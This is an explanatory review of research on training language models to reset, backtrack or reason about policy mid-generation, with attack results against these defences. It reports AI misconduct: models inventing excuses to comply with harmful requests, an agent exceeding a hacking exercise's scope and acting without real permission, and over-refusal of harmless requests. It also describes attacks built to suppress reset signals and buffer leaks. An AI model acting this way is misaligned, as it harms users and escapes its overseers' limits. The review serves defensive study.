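The full method cut Llama's violations by about 71% and Gemma's by about 44%. The paper's abstract gives Llama's starting rate as 6.1%, which doesn't match the results table and is the same as Gemma's final rate. The reductions call for some caution because Llama Guard 2 both selected the training examples and scored the results, so the models may partly have learned what that classifier flags.

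Supervised training alone did little. Llama reset on about 2 of the 1,033 prompts and delivered about 50 violations, so it caught at most 2 of about 52. When the researchers prefilled a compliant opening, however, it reset 66.7% of the time, and the attack success rate was 25.2%, against 85.6% for the supervised baseline. The supervised examples had used unsafe text from other sources, and the model learned to reset after inserted text but hardly ever after its own. Testing only with prefills would therefore have made the training look fairly effective. Off-policy training data can't fully explain the failure, though, because DPO also used text from other sources, and after DPO the model did reset in its own responses.

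### Repeated sampling and speed

The main results used greedy decoding (temperature 0). With random sampling at temperature 1, the baselines became much less safe, while the reset models became only slightly less safe. The researchers also sampled ten responses to each prompt and counted the prompts with at least one violation, to imitate a user who keeps trying.

| Model | Greedy decoding | One random sample | At least one violation in ten |
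|---|---|---|---|
| Llama baseline | 5.2% | 14.4% | 66% |
| Llama with resets | 1.5% | 2.8% | 16% |
| Gemma baseline | 10.8% | 25.2% | over 80% |
| Gemma with resets | 6.1% | 7.6% | 39% |

A single sample from a reset model was also safer than the better of two samples from its baseline. This is probably the most useful result for ordinary deployment, where operators often sample at random. But a persistent user could still get a harmful response from the reset Llama on about one prompt in six, and more tries would raise that share.

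Generating tokens that are later discarded slows the response. On the harmful prompts, users of the Llama model would wait about one second longer on average for the first word they could keep, and the system delivered about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. An operator can reduce this slowdown by subtracting a penalty from the reset token's raw score before each token is picked. A penalty of 5 removed most of the slowdown and left safety at a similar level, but a penalty of 20 roughly doubled the violation rate. On ordinary prompts the model seldom reset, so throughput hardly changed and the delay was small.

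### How many resets prevented a violation

Llama reset on 49.9% of the 1,033 prompts, or about 515. The DPO baseline committed a violation on 5.2% of the same prompts, or about 54. Even if Llama reset on all 54 of those, the other 461 or so resets, roughly nine in ten, were on prompts that the baseline answered safely, so they couldn't have averted a violation that the baseline would have committed.

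Some of the 461 resets may have stopped violations that the baseline would not have begun, so they aren't necessarily all false stops (harmless responses that a check interrupts or withdraws). The baseline and the reset model are different models, so they write different drafts. The reset model may start harmful answers more often, because neither kind of preference pair directly lowers the probability of a harmful opening, whereas the baseline's DPO training favors a safe response over an unsafe one from the first token.

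Other results in the paper do suggest that many resets were unnecessary. If a penalty of 5 recovers most of the lost speed, it must remove many resets or at least the most expensive ones, and safety hardly changed without them. At a penalty of 20, the violation rate was still only about 3%, below the baseline's 5.2%. Few resets can have survived a penalty that large, since it divides the odds of a reset by almost 500 million. So part of the improvement seems to come from better drafts. (A model that can't reset may also refuse in ordinary words, so this comparison isn't clean either.)

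Zhang and colleagues acknowledge false positives, in which the model discards a harmless start, and give an example. Asked for a tutorial on fake news, the model refused in the words of the computer HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, then reset and refused again more politely. This wasted some tokens but did no other harm. The paper doesn't report what share of resets were false positives, which would require labeling the discarded drafts.

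### Attacks

The researchers then tested the models against four attacks. They assumed an attacker who has the model's weights and knows about the reset token, but can't put that token into a prompt or change its probability directly. In the adaptive attack, a version of GCG searched for text that would draw out a harmful response and keep the model from resetting. It had up to an hour of computing time per prompt, about four times the usual amount. The brackets in the table show the share of responses with a reset.

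| Attack | Llama baseline | Llama with resets | Gemma baseline | Gemma with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 85.0% | 2.6% (98.9%) | 50.4% | 11.6% (92.7%) |
| GCG | 62.5% | 16.5% (69.0%) | 77.0% | 32.0% (53.0%) |
| Adaptive | 73.0% | 21.0% (36.5%) | 82.0% | 27.5% (34.5%) |
| AutoDAN | 84.0% | 37.0% (84.5%) | 82.0% | 60.0% (23.5%) |

Resets helped against every attack tested, although the training had included none. The adaptive attack roughly halved the frequency of resets on Llama compared with plain GCG, but it succeeded only slightly more often (21.0% versus 16.5%). On 200 prompts, that is a difference of nine successes, which could be chance.

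One explanation is that the attacker has to prevent a reset at every token, so a long harmful response gives the model many chances to reset. However, in at least 42.5% of the adaptive attempts on Llama, the model neither reset nor gave a harmful response. Those attempts failed for some other reason, perhaps because the search had to optimize for two goals at once.

AutoDAN did better than the adaptive attack without targeting resets, so 21.0% is not an upper limit on what an informed attacker could achieve. A defence needs testing against the strongest attack that can be adapted to it, but the paper doesn't include the obvious next test, an AutoDAN-style attack that also suppresses resets. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AutoDAN works well because its long prompts look unlike anything in the training data, and they conclude that all their models remain far from adequately robust.

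Llama also failed under AutoDAN in a second way, by resetting and then writing a harmful response anyway. It reset in 84.5% of attempts, yet 37.0% of attempts succeeded. Even if all of the 15.5% without a reset succeeded, at least 21.5% of attempts must have succeeded after one, which is about a quarter of all resets under this attack. The attacking prompt remains in the context after a reset, so it can influence the second response as it did the first.

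The operator can easily fix this failure by treating the reset token as an alarm and returning a preset refusal instead of the model's second attempt. AutoDAN's success rate on Llama would then be at most 15.5%. The fix would help much less on Gemma, because Gemma reset in only 23.5% of attempts.

### A second team's results

In *ERPO*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained their own reset models to compare with a method in which the model reasons about a request before answering. The table shows attack success rates on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with ordinary DPO for comparison.

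| Model | Prefill, DPO | Prefill, resets | AutoDAN, DPO | AutoDAN, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 90.8% | 0.2% | 80% | 82% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 59.2% | 0.4% | 80% | 50% |
| Qwen2-7B | 71.9% | 76.5% | 56% | 56% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 76.9% | 3.9% | 78% | 8% |

The defence against prefills worked on three of the four models and failed completely on the base version of Qwen2-7B. Against AutoDAN, resets improved on DPO only for the two chat models. One of these, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had resisted every AutoDAN attempt before any further training, so adding resets this way would have made it easier to attack.

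Training with resets also had drawbacks that the original paper didn't find. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 81.5% to 74.9%, while ordinary DPO left it almost unchanged. On XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful, the score fell from 88.5% to 82.0%. On Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the XSTest score also fell, from 89.0% to 78.5%, but DPO without resets lowered it much further, to 53.0%.

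These comparisons probably understate what resets can do, because Feng and colleagues were promoting a rival method and trained the reset models with their DPO settings, whereas Zhang and colleagues searched for good settings. Still, resets depend so much on the model and the settings that they need testing on each new model.

In the same experiments, course-correction had nearly the opposite strengths to training with resets. After course-correction training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct still resisted every AutoDAN attempt, and GCG succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 52% after training with resets. But the success of the prefill attack fell only from 61.9% to 59.6%. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that this model corrected course in 96.3% of continuations even before any such training. The difference may come from the prefills. Xu and colleagues took theirs from harmful answers, while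 the attack inserts a cheerful promise to help, which contains little for a model to correct.

A reset also depends on the model detecting the harm. On requests about toxic molecules and proteins, attacks succeeded against the reset version of Llama-3-8B 93.8% of the time, compared with 97.2% for DPO. In one published example, the reset model answered a request for how to make a hazardous chemical by listing starting materials, and it didn't reset. Such an answer looks like any other chemistry, so nothing in the text would trigger a reset if the model doesn't identify the compound as dangerous.

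### One bad sentence in a long answer

In the paper's examples, resets come early. When asked for a manifesto urging violence, Llama wrote "Sure," and reset, which wasted almost nothing. Later resets waste more tokens. If the model has written $n$ tokens when it resets and the replacement has $m$, it generates $n + m + 1$ tokens to deliver $m$. If it resets at token 900 because of an offensive remark and then writes a 1,000-token replacement, it would generate 1,901 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, the user would wait about 18 seconds longer than without the reset.

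Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, object that resets discard good text along with the bad. In their example, a model writes pages of good code with one offensive comment, and deleting only the comment would keep the code. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) provides a rough comparison, though it rewinds text to adjust the model's hidden states, not to enforce a policy. Going back to the beginning instead of a few tokens about doubled the overhead for the responses that needed rewinding.

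Starting again also risks a new violation. Suppose one in ten long answers contains a stray offensive sentence. Unless the discarded draft helps the model avoid another one, the replacement has the same one-in-ten chance of containing one, and if the model resets again, it has to generate a third answer.

After a reset, the model may refuse instead of answering. In the safety data, a reset was followed by the safe response to a prompt that had also drawn an unsafe one, and the safe response to a harmful request is usually a refusal. A model trained this way might reset after making a tasteless joke in a history essay, then refuse to write about history. Nobody has measured this, since the safety tests used harmful requests. The remedy for AutoDAN, which returns a fixed refusal after every reset, would always cause the model to refuse in such cases.

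Sel and colleagues tested violations in the middle of an answer with 100 prefills that began helpfully and then turned toxic. The chat version of Gemma-2-9B responded unsafely to 52% of them, a model trained with a reset method to 45%, and a model using their own partial-deletion method to 9%. However, the reset result is weak evidence about Zhang and colleagues' method, because in describing the experiment Sel and colleagues attribute the reset baseline to Qi and colleagues, whose recovery examples contain no reset token. If the baseline left the toxic prefill in place, the judge may have counted it against the model, because the judge was instructed to fail any response that contained harmful information, even if a refusal followed.

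## Training a model to delete only the offending passage

BSAFE, the partial-deletion method from Sel and colleagues, replaces only the offending passage, whereas a reset discards the whole draft. After writing a passage that breaks a rule, a BSAFE model emits a token that opens a correction, copies out the passage word for word, emits a second token, and writes a replacement. It then continues the answer. Each special token identifies a rule, so an operator can make corrections under that rule more or less likely. For example, someone testing a model's medical knowledge could turn off the rule against medical advice.

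The researchers trained five small models on 128,000 generated questions, with answers that turned harmful partway through. They tested four of these models with harmful prefills on HEx-PHI. The ordinary chat versions responded unsafely to 61.0–77.0% of requests, and the trained versions, called BSAFE, to 5.0–6.3%.

The probability of a backtracking token was also a useful warning sign. The team fine-tuned a BSAFE model on 100 harmful examples while keeping its behaviour close to the original at chosen, protected positions. Prefills on HEx-PHI then succeeded 80.3% of the time when the team protected only the first few tokens, as Qi and colleagues had done, and 7.7% of the time when they protected every position where the original model gave backtracking tokens a combined probability above 1%.

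Copying the passage slows BSAFE down, and its generated training answers were poor. When Gemini 2.0 compared replies to chat questions, it chose the BSAFE model's reply only 28.2% of the time and the ordinary chat model's 71.8%. The original tests did not show this because they measured usefulness only with maths problems, on which scores hardly changed.

### Deleting a counted number of tokens

*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (RLBF; Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2025) addressed both problems. The model first emits a category token for the kind of violation, then a "backtrack by X" token, where X is the number of tokens to delete. An output handler, which is software between the model and the user, removes the X tokens before the signal and continues with whatever the model writes next.

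As with a reset, the deleted passage stays in the model's input. (Diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions instead of writing left to right, can replace the text itself, as *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does when a small classifier flags the first block of a response.)

Deletion takes far fewer tokens than the late reset described earlier, which took 1,901 tokens to deliver a 1,000-token answer. Deleting a 12-token offensive remark would bring the total for such an answer to 1,014 tokens, including the two signal tokens. RLBF used an average of 72.6 fewer tokens per correction than BSAFE's copying, which saves roughly 2.5 to 3.5 seconds on a hosted model.

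### Violations inserted into good answers

Training starts with supervised examples built by a method called BSAFE+. The model being trained answers questions from chat datasets, and the researchers insert a harmful passage into each answer at a random place where it fits. Because they have the original answer, they know exactly how much to delete and how the text should continue. This fixed the quality problem, since the BSAFE+ model's replies won 49.4% of comparisons with the ordinary chat model's.

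The paper's description of the training input is unclear on an important point. Let $p$ be the question, $a$ and $b$ the parts of the good answer before and after the insertion, and $v$ the inserted violation. The printed formula trains the model on

$$p \oplus a \;\longrightarrow\; \text{category} \oplus \text{backtrack by } X \oplus b'$$

where $b'$ is $b$ with slight adjustments. The violation $v$ appears on neither side. Taken literally, this would teach the model to signal a deletion straight after good text, and the handler would then delete X tokens of that good text. The input was more likely $p \oplus a \oplus v$, with the model learning only what to write after the violation, as in the reset method. The trained models do recover from inserted violations, which supports this reading. But the paper also describes the violations as "effectively replaced" by the command, which fits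 the printed version. Anyone reproducing the method would have to settle this first.

### Rewards from an external critic

The second stage uses reinforcement learning on responses the model writes itself. A separate language model, the critic, reads each response, marks any violating passage and names its category. The reward depends on the critic's verdict and on whether the model signalled a deletion.

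| What the model did | Reward | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a clean response, no deletion | +1.0 | Encourage safe drafts |
| Deleted a violation and continued well | +1.0 | Encourage successful correction |
| Deleted a violation, but the result was unsafe, incoherent or useless | −0.2 | Discourage poor corrections |
| Deleted harmless text | −0.5 | Discourage false stops |
| Left a violation in place | −1.0 | Discourage missed violations |

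The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The researchers also kept training on the supervised examples during this stage so that the model would keep the behaviour it had learned from them.

These values determine how sure a model should be before it deletes something. Suppose the rest of the response is clean, the critic would call the passage a violation with probability $q$, and a correction succeeds with probability $c$. Leaving the passage in place earns $1 - 2q$ on average. Deleting it earns $q(1.2c - 0.2) - 0.5(1 - q)$, which is higher when

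$$q > \frac{1.5}{2.3 + 1.2c}$$

A model whose corrections always succeed should delete any passage with more than about a 43% chance of being a violation. If its corrections always fail, the threshold rises to 65%.

A clean draft and a corrected one earn the same reward. The rewards therefore do little to discourage violations that the model can reliably correct, although Sel and colleagues describe them as encouraging safe drafts. Only the supervised examples teach the model to delete the exact passage, because the rewards don't penalize deleting too much. A model that deletes a whole paragraph to remove one rude word still earns +1.0 if the remaining text is safe, coherent and useful.

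### One example from start to finish

Suppose a museum's assistant must not give out staff phone numbers. A visitor asks how to book a school tour, and the model gives a good answer: "School tours run on weekdays. You can book on our website." To make a supervised example, the researchers insert "Call Maria on extension 4417." between the two sentences. If the insertion is nine tokens long, the model learns to follow it with a privacy token, a "backtrack by 9" token and the sentence about the website.

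In the reinforcement stage, the model answers a similar question and generates the extension itself. It then emits the two signal tokens and finishes the answer. The critic confirms that the nine tokens broke the rule and that the remaining text is useful, so the response receives a reward of +1.0. The reward would have been −0.5 if the model had deleted "School tours run on weekdays" instead, −0.2 if it had deleted the extension and then printed it again, and −1.0 if it had left the extension in place.

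After training, the handler deletes the offending passage without the critic. If the handler has held back at least those nine tokens, the visitor sees only the two good sentences.

### Attack success and usefulness

Sel and colleagues compared RLBF with ordinary instruction tuning, reinforcement learning without backtracking, BSAFE+ alone and Circuit Breakers. Circuit Breakers, described by Zou, Phan and colleagues in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), trains a model to divert the hidden states that lead to harmful output, so that generation breaks down when the model starts to produce it.

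All figures in the table are attack success rates. The first two rows cover Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with one to nine billion parameters. They use LMSYS, a benchmark of chat questions, first with harmful questions and then with harmful text inserted partway through the response. The other rows cover GCG and changes to the sampling settings.

| Test | Instruction tuning | Ordinary RL | Circuit Breakers | BSAFE+ | RLBF |
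|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions | 24–28% | 22–25% | 17–21% | 14–17% | 1–2% |
| Harmful text inserted mid-response | 68–81% | 61–72% | 13–18% | 3–6% | 3–7% |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6% | 62.6% | 10.7% | 6.6% | 4.7% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 38.3% | 13.4% | 5.7% | 4.3% |
| Sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 81.8% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 51.7% | 12.4% | 5.0% | 3.7% |

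BSAFE+ alone matched RLBF on inserted text, which resembles its training data, but did much worse on harmful questions, where the model writes the violation itself. Supervised training with resets had the same weakness. Models seem to handle these questions better when they practise on their own responses, but only in combination with backtracking, since ordinary reinforcement learning barely helped.

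The paper doesn't name the judge that scored the attacks. If the judge resembled the critic whose verdicts RLBF was trained on, RLBF would have had an advantage. The Circuit Breakers baseline may also be weak. In their own tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zou and colleagues reduced the success rates of GCG and prefill attacks to 2.5% and 3.3%, though with different prompts and scoring.

Sel and colleagues call these attacks adaptive, but standard GCG searches for text that makes a model comply. An attacker who knew about RLBF would also try to suppress the deletion signal, as Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attack did with the reset token. The ablation below gives a rough idea of what such an attacker could gain.

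Scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and maths stayed within 0.3 points of those of the instruction-tuned models. Llama 3 8B, for example, scored 63.1% on grade-school maths before and after training. This is reassuring about general ability, but the BSAFE results showed that such benchmarks can miss a large drop in the quality of chat replies. They also barely test for false stops, because exam questions rarely contain anything that a model might wrongly delete.

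### How much comes from backtracking

RLBF could lower attack success either by making the model write safer drafts or by making it delete violations from unsafe ones. To separate these effects, the researchers blocked the deletion signal in a trained model and repeated the test with harmful questions. The paper doesn't name the model, but the results match those for Llama 3 1B.

| Model | Attack success |
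|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 24% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 22% |
| RLBF, all backtracking blocked | 18% |
| BSAFE+ | 14% |
| RLBF, backtracking blocked only mid-response | 7% |
| RLBF | 1% |

Starting from ordinary reinforcement learning, the 21-point improvement breaks down as

$$22 - 1 = (22 - 18) + (18 - 7) + (7 - 1) = 4 + 11 + 6$$

RLBF was 4 points safer than ordinary reinforcement learning with backtracking blocked, which suggests that its drafts were slightly safer. The other 17 points came from backtracking. Of these, 6 depended on deleting text in the middle of a response, and 11 remained when the model could backtrack anywhere except the middle.

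If the model writes the same drafts whether or not it can backtrack, it caught about 94% of its own violations (17 of every 18). With backtracking blocked mid-response, it still caught about 61% (11 of every 18).

The drafts may not be the same, though. Training rewarded corrected responses as much as clean ones, so the model may have learned to produce more violations in its drafts and rely on deleting them. In that case, 18% overstates how unsafe the model would have been without learning to backtrack, and some of the 17 points only offset those extra violations. Making the comparisons in a different order could also divide the credit differently. The percentages are whole numbers from one small model, without error bars, so the 4 points in particular are uncertain.

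The 6 points don't measure the advantage of partial deletion over a reset, because a reset token can also act mid-response. The comparison also used harmful questions, where the right response is usually a refusal and there may be little good text to save.

### Whether the model inherits the critic's blind spots

The model learns what counts as a violation largely from the critic, so its check may repeat the critic's mistakes. If the critic misses a real violation in the model's output, the model receives a reward of +1.0 for leaving it in place and −0.5 for deleting it. If the critic flags harmless text, the model receives +1.0 for deleting it and −1.0 for keeping it.

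The model learned a good deal about harm before this training, and it also learns from supervised examples containing violations that the researchers inserted. But the reinforcement stage can train the model to act against that knowledge wherever the critic is wrong.

In the researchers' own check on 100 hand-made question–response pairs, the critic was 97.6% to 98.0% accurate, depending on the prompt. But the pairs consist of 43 high-severity, 38 medium-severity and 19 low-severity violations. These add up to 100, so the set apparently had no harmless responses and couldn't be used to measure false alarms. Accuracy is also a limited guide to a judge's quality. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) found in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* that judges' reliability varied by an order of magnitude in ways that accuracy scores didn't show.

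Sel and colleagues repeated the training with a weaker critic, Llama 3 8B, which scored 82.0% on the same 100 pairs. Attack success rose only slightly on harmful questions, from 1–2% to 2–4%, and stayed at 3–7% for inserted text. This is better than some other results would suggest. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with imperfect judges, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

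The researchers conclude that the gains don't depend on critic accuracy alone. That seems right for the violations they tested, but a model could still inherit its critic's blind spots. The weaker critic had an 18% error rate, and 19% of the violations in the set were mild, so it may have missed almost nothing serious. Scattered errors may also do less damage than consistent ones, so experiments that train with random errors, such as the controlled ones in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), don't settle how a persistent blind spot would affect a model.

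In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained small models, without backtracking, against a commercial safety judge called Jev. They tracked Jev's blind spots, the harmful responses it confidently rated as safe. When the reward was Jev's estimated probability that a response was safe, these misses fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts in the main Llama run. In most runs, however, they made up a growing share of the remaining harmful responses.

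When the researchers reduced Jev's verdict to a yes or no, misses rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. Attack success on HarmBench still fell, from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so someone checking only a benchmark would not have seen the problem. The yes-or-no version is the closer comparison to RLBF, whose critic also gives verdicts instead of probabilities.

Another model counted these misses, and it probably counted too many. When people checked responses from two other runs that Jev had passed and the other model had flagged, they found only 13.3% harmful. Two newer judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught only one of the ten confident misses that the final human labels marked as harmful. But none of the ten got a harmful label from both annotators, so many may be borderline.

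A model can also learn a critic's false alarms. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know", with another language model as judge. The judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On questions it hadn't seen in training, the trained Llama model then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known before training. Its overall accuracy and refusal rate didn't reveal the loss. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent it, because they doubted the same answers.

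RLBF's critic has some unusually strict standards that could spread in this way. One example in its prompt marks "man" as a violation in "A good leader is a man who works really hard", and another marks "She" in a description of a nurse's job. A model trained on such verdicts might start deleting gendered words where they are appropriate. This is only an analogy, since Yue and Vance studied short factual answers. When they tried a refusal task, the judges' errors didn't cluster by category, so the question remained open for refusals.

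### What a user may see before deletion

The handler can only hide text that it hasn't sent yet. Sel and colleagues propose a small buffer, which holds back the most recent tokens, but they give no size for it. If the buffer holds $B$ tokens and the model signals a deletion of $X$ tokens, the user has already received

$$\max(0,\; X - B)$$

of them. With a buffer of 20 tokens and a violation of 60, the first 40 reach the screen before the handler can remove them. A late signal makes this worse, because the model can only delete backwards from its current position and has to count any good text written since the violation.

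A 60-token buffer would hide the whole passage, and at 50 tokens per second it would delay the text by only 1.2 seconds. But the operator doesn't know in advance how long a violation will be. A short insult fits in a small buffer, while a set of dangerous instructions may run to hundreds of tokens before the model recognises the violation. For the most serious categories, the operator would have to hold back the whole response, as with a reset.

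The buffer also protects only people who use the model through the operator's software. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can read the raw output, including the passage the buffer would have hidden. On a hosted service, a user could later ask the model to repeat the passage if the operator leaves it in the model's input. The operator can avoid this by passing only the displayed text to the next turn.

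## Training a model to check its reasoning or admit a violation afterwards

Deleting a passage protects the user only if the operator has held back enough text. With a reasoning model, the operator can do this by hiding the chain of thought that the model writes before its answer. If the model starts planning a forbidden answer there and then switches to a refusal, the user sees only the refusal. Hiding the reasoning doesn't protect against violations that first appear in the answer, such as a phone number that never came up in the reasoning.

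Developers have trained models to use this hidden text to check requests against a policy and to recover from bad reasoning. OpenAI has also tried having a model report what was wrong with its answer after finishing it.

### Deliberative alignment

In December 2024, OpenAI published a method for teaching reasoning models the wording of its policies, which it had used on o1 and related models. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes four steps:

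1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give it requests together with the policy text for the relevant category, and let it reason and answer. A scoring model that can also read the policy filters the results.
3. Remove the policy text from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the requests, chains of thought and answers.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, with rewards from the same scoring model.

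The third step is the most important because the chains of thought cite and apply rules that are no longer in the prompt. The model can predict this reasoning well only by learning the rules. In earlier methods, the policy determined which answers earned a reward, and the model had to infer the rules from many examples.

In OpenAI's published example, a user asks for an untraceable way to pay for a website so that the police can't find them, and encodes the request in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher. o1 decodes the message, writes "Let's check the policy", works out that the user wants help breaking the law and is using the cipher to get around the rules, and refuses. o1 checked the user's request and hadn't drafted a harmful answer, so it had no violation of its own to catch.

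OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o both at refusing jailbreaks and at answering harmless requests. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the policy training contributed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) still states that reasoning allows the company's models to follow its policies. It also reports that, in simulated office work, adding instructions to the prompt on when to ask for the user's approval cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data, from 18.8% to 8.0%. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had trained to be careful with such actions, the rate was 3.4% without the instructions and 3.0% with them.

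### Recovering from flawed reasoning

Reasoning can lead a model to a harmful answer as well as to a refusal, and a bad start makes a harmful answer more likely. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, took the first 200 words of reasoning from a small, unsafe model and inserted them into other models' chains of thought. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, this reduced a 32-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers from 72.2% to 35.1%. Conversely, inserting 200 words of the larger model's reasoning raised the small model's share from 14.0% to 51.1%.

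Their method, RECAP, trains a model on such bad starts. The training set had 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that a model might wrongly refuse, and 3,000 maths problems. For about half of the first two groups, the researchers began the chain of thought with up to 500 words of another model's flawed reasoning, which leaned towards complying with the harmful requests and refusing the harmless ones. The model had to continue from there, and its reward depended only on its final answer.

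The algorithm was DAPO, a variant of the GRPO method used in RLBF. It gives each continuation in a sampled group a value based on its reward $R_i$:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If one of four continuations refuses a harmful request and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the refusal gets a value of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training then makes the recovery more likely and the other continuations less likely. As in training with resets, it adjusts only the tokens after the inserted text. The algorithm skips any prompt on which every continuation earns 0, so a model has to recover occasionally before it can learn to do so reliably.

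The main comparison is with the same reinforcement learning on the same prompts, but without flawed reasoning. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1:

| Test | Before training | Ordinary RL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, safe answers | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| Same, with unsafe reasoning inserted | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
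| WildJailbreak (disguised harmful requests), safe answers | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| XSTest, helpful answers to harmless requests | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |
| GSM8K, correct answers | 90.3% | 93.7% | 93.7% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. RECAP avoided this increase in refusals, probably because it also trained the model to abandon needless ones. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, RECAP and ordinary training both scored 99.0% on StrongREJECT without inserted reasoning. When the researchers inserted unsafe reasoning, RECAP again did much better, scoring 98.1% compared with 80.5% for ordinary training.

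When Peng and colleagues inserted safe reasoning instead of flawed reasoning, the model ended up less safe than with ordinary reinforcement learning, apparently because it could earn the reward just by following the inserted reasoning. Inserting unsafe reasoning into every harmful prompt also worked less well than inserting it into only some of them, because the model then never practised starting safely by itself.

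The WildJailbreak result matters most for an internal check because nobody inserted any reasoning in that test. Supervised training with reset tokens had taught models to recover from other models' text but hardly ever from their own, whereas RECAP's benefits carried over to the model's own reasoning. It isn't clear whether the model catches more of its own bad plans or makes fewer of them. Separating the two would take an experiment like the RLBF one that blocked deletions.

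Peng and colleagues report that RECAP models reconsider their reasoning more often, but this can't fully explain why their answers are safer. In one test, the researchers replaced the entire chain of thought with unsafe reasoning, so that the model had to answer at once, with no chance to revise it. The two RECAP models still gave safe answers 98.1% and 96.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% after ordinary training. RECAP training must therefore also have taught them to disregard bad reasoning when they answer.

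In another adaptive attack, the researchers reinserted the same flawed reasoning each time the model recovered from it. After three rounds, the RECAP-trained model still gave safe answers 97.4% of the time. Attacks on the prompt succeeded more often. GCG succeeded 11.9% of the time and requests disguised as programming tasks succeeded 15–21% of the time, though both rates were less than half of those after ordinary training.

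### Models that talk themselves into complying

Reasoning can also undo a correct judgement. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied open-weight models that developers had trained to reason about maths, science or code. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT requests before that training and to 60% to 95% afterwards. Both measurements used the same harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, with a strict threshold of 2.

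In 20% to 60% of these harmful answers, depending on the model, the chain of thought contained an excuse that the user hadn't offered. When asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model wrote that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. Others wrote that a question was hypothetical or meant for a story. When asked directly, the models still labelled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe, and in more than 85% of the cases with an excuse, the model had already written in its reasoning that the request was harmful or illegal.

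An excuse in a model's reasoning might not affect its decision. To test this, the researchers measured how harmful the model s1.1-7B internally rated a request as it reasoned. The rating tended to fall after an excuse. When they raised it again, the model's answers became less harmful and refusals returned. So the excuses seem to work partly by changing the model's judgement of the request, even though the same model would call the request unsafe if asked.

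Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, attribute a much higher share, 93.7%, of DeepSeek-R1's unsafe answers on WildJailbreak to the model recognising a danger and then overriding that judgement. Much of the difference arises because they include cases where the model decided that it could answer as long as it added a warning. These make up 57% of the overrides, and the warning leaves the harmful text in place, much as Mistral-7B kept toxic phrases and added milder ones. The other 43% are benign reinterpretations and faulty logic, which account for about 40% of all unsafe answers ($0.937 \times 0.43$), within Yong and Bach's range. WildJailbreak requests are also often disguised, so some of the model's excuses for answering may have come from the user.

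Mao and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3 models on corrected versions of their own reasoning, using 15,000 harmful requests. One version kept the flawed reasoning and added a self-check at the end, and the model was trained only on the self-check and the answer. The other version rewrote the flawed part to point out the danger and move directly to a refusal. The table gives averages for Qwen3-32B over five safety tests and four reasoning tests. SafeKey is an earlier safety-training method.

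| Further training | Attack success | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 85.8 |
| SafeKey | 9.6% | 75.0 |
| Self-check after the flawed reasoning | 9.9% | 83.6 |
| Flawed reasoning rewritten | 6.1% | 84.9 |

Teaching the model not to make the excuse worked better here than teaching it to catch the excuse afterwards, except on Qwen3-8B, where the two worked equally well. Training only on harmful requests could plausibly have made the models too cautious, but the table can't show whether it did, because neither set of tests includes harmless requests that sound harmful.

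Yong and Bach added just 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training of s1.1-7B, and the resulting model refused more than 95% of the requests on their safety benchmarks while keeping its reasoning ability. The failure they found may therefore be fairly easy to prevent in a model that answers questions.

Agents on long tasks are a harder case. The GPT-6 Astra system card includes a UK AISI test that put the model in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled out using it. In a subset of runs chosen as more likely to go wrong, Astra considered the scope of the exercise in its reasoning every time but still often went beyond that scope. It frequently tried to ask the user for permission,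 but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, in some cases after recognising that they were automated.

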